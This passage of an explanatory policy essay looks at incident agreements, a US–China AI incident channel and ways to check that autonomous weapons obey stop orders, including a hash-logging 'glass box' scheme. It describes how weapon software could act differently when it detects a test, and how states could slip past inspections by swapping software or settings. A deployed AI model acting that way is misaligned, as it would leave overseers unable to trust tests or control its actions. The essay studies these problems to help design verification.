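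The signals are an even closer precedent. Under the agreement, rival captains used a common code to say what they were doing, but neither could control the other's ship. In 2014, China, the United States and other Pacific countries adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which also includes standard signals for warships. States that already exchange such signals could add one for a disarmed boat without accepting orders from each other.

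Applying the 1972 agreement to weapons without crews is harder. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on a US drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The fighter's pilot could take risks with a drone that he might not have taken with a crewed aircraft. The agreement also relies on captains to answer signals and use their judgement, which an autonomous boat may not be able to do.

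*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement. States would agree on how autonomous systems should behave near each other and how governments should communicate after an incident. Related proposals included marking autonomous systems to show their degree of autonomy and keeping them out of certain areas.

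The main difficulty is that a useful agreement would have to reveal something about how each country's weapons behave, which an enemy could exploit. If a navy announces that its autonomous boats turn away from any ship that comes within 500 metres, merchant captains know what to expect, but an enemy can use a few fishing vessels to herd the boats. The agreement could instead set a minimum, such as never approaching within 500 metres of a civilian ship, and let each navy keep its other rules secret.

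CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) applied the idea to uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific and noted that adversaries had previously agreed on rules for managing encounters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also suggests an autonomous incidents agreement, on the grounds that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

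Little work has been done on the details of such an agreement. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to explore whether one was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that, at the end of a workshop on the subject, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

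Scenario exercises indicate that confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, War on the Rocks reported. The same exercises suggested that uncrewed systems could help keep a crisis stable, presumably because governments find it easier to accept the loss of a drone than the death of a pilot. An incidents agreement would probably help most in peacetime, by preventing a stray boat from causing a crisis.

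### Does the US–China incident channel cover weapons?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House called these "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate communication channel. None of these statements mentions autonomous weapons or a procedure for stopping them, but none excludes weapons either.

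Most of the uses experts expected for the channel were civilian or concerned cyberattacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo gave the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution imagined an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The channel might need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions.

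Those people would be poorly placed to stop a drone. They might know which company ran a misbehaving agent, but they wouldn't normally be able to contact the crew of an armed boat. To use the channel for weapons, the governments would have to connect it to their armed forces and agree on what a request must contain, such as the weapon's position, its course and the reason for stopping it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). With an alert, the other government would at least know that an attack might be an accident, but no one would be obliged to stop a weapon. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent had earlier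 suggested talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

A separate military channel may be a better place for stop requests. Shortly before the September summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* noted that neither government had officially endorsed the recommendations, which also included a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Jiang warned that without a shared definition, the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The September agreement included faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but this was separate from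 the AI channel.

The presidents discussed military AI more directly in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him giving a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

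The narrower version probably would not cover a single loitering munition, since using one is not a major military operation. Neither version requires an emergency stop. Even the broader one might allow a person to launch the munition and then lose all ability to stop it, because that person was involved in the decision to launch.

The understanding also did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two countries have agreed to talk about AI incidents and, by Bessent's account, have agreed on a principle of human involvement. No public evidence shows that they have agreed to stop their weapons at each other's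 request, or even to build weapons that can be stopped.

### What an inspector can and can't test

Inspectors could pick 59 munitions at random, send each a stop order and time the response, then repeat the trial with a jammer running. But they couldn't easily show that the munitions would run the same software in a war. A technician could load another version after the inspectors left, and changing a single setting may be enough to make a munition carry on when jammed instead of halting.

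Software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars ran their pollution controls fully in laboratory tests and less on the road. A munition could likewise be programmed to obey every stop order only when it was at a known test range.

A country's confidence would therefore rise very little after a successful test. Suppose A is 60% confident that B's weapons are programmed to halt under jamming. If B is honest, its weapons always pass the inspection. If B is cheating, they still pass 90% of the time. After a pass, A's confidence is

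0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 62.5%.

In the harsher version of the assurance game, A needed to be more than about 83% confident that its rival was complying. Passing an inspection would raise A's confidence in the rival that far only if inspectors caught more than 70% of cheats.

A separate stop circuit would make inspection easier, because inspectors could examine the circuit without understanding the targeting software. They could seal it and look for broken seals on later visits. Someone could still cut a wire before launch, but would have to do so on every weapon, and the enemy might find the cut wires in the wreckage.

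States could also use captured weapons to check each other's software. Each government could deposit a hash of its approved software with a neutral body. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file even slightly produces a different code. If an enemy recovered a munition with readable memory, the body could calculate the hash of its software and compare it with the deposited one, without either government publishing the software. But the captor could have altered the munition, an encrypted memory might be unreadable, and armies that update their drones every week would have to deposit a new hash each time.

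Combat provides some evidence of whether a state's weapons halt when jamming cuts the link that carries stop orders. If B promises that its weapons do so and they keep hitting targets inside an area A is jamming, A has reason to suspect cheating. A can't be sure, because the link may have resisted the jamming or the weapon may have had a permission that hadn't expired. This evidence also comes only after the attacks have happened.

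### Gubrud and Altmann's glass box

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) addressed the slightly different problem of verifying a ban they supported, which would cover most autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Inspectors would need to show that a person had chosen each target. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that proving software has no hidden autonomous option is "virtually impossible" and that governments would find the attempt far too intrusive. They proposed instead to check after a suspicious attack whether a person had been in control of it.

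The system would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records the video and data shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander.
2. The console calculates a hash of this record, and a tamper-proof "glass box" stores the hash with the time of the order. The box's hardware and software are open to inspection, hence the name.
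3. Another glass box on the weapon records when it fires and receives the hash from the console.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and check the boxes, while the state keeps the full records.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the hash.

If the weapon's box recorded a shot at 14:05:08 and the console's box recorded the order to attack at 14:05:12, the order can't have caused the shot. A state also couldn't edit the video months later without detection, because the new version wouldn't match the original's hash.

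The same boxes could record emergency stops. One would log when the console sent a stop order, and the other would log when the weapon received it and when its firing circuit opened. If the order arrived eight seconds before a munition hit a weather radar and the circuit stayed closed, investigators would know that the weapon had failed to carry out a valid order. If the order never arrived, they would examine the communications link.

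A hash can show that a record hasn't changed since the box stored the hash, but not that the record was true in the first place. An army could film a soldier pressing buttons at a console while the weapon chose its own targets, and the fake recording would still match its hash. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave the order. Their matching time stamps make forgery harder, because the staged order would have to come at the right moment before the weapon fired.

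The design suits an uncrewed boat that returns to port much better than a single-use weapon. The console is supposed to send the hash to the weapon right after the engagement, but a loitering munition has destroyed itself by then. Its box may be in pieces at the target, where the enemy is more likely than the inspectors to find it. The munition could send its data home just before impact, but jamming might block the transmission, which could also give away the munition's position.

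The records could also reveal more than the paper suggests, because each hash comes with the time of an attack. The times would show how often an army was firing and when it paused, perhaps to resupply. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish" from the database, but that is true only of the hashes. The organisation could keep the times sealed until an investigation, although inspectors would still see how many hashes they had collected.

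An even bigger problem is that a state could leave weapons off the organisation's register, which would need to list every remotely operated weapon. Small drones are cheap and easy to hide. If an unregistered drone struck a town, the state could deny owning it. It could also claim that shelling had destroyed the records of a registered one. Treaty rules could treat missing records as evidence of a violation, but armies do lose records in wars, so honest ones would sometimes be blamed.

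Gubrud and Altmann reasonably argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to conceal, because militarily powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing. Their argument is more persuasive for a ban on such weapons than for a stop requirement, because a state that may legally test autonomous weapons can do all its testing in the open and change the lost-link setting just before a war.

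They also point out that states regularly obey some rules that have no compliance measures, such as the bans on blinding lasers and on dumdum bullets, which expand in the body. A duty to have a stop could work the same way, because most armies would gain from complying. A duty to halt under jamming would be harder to keep without checks, because an army that obeyed it alone could lose a battle, which is much less likely for an army that gives up dumdum bullets.
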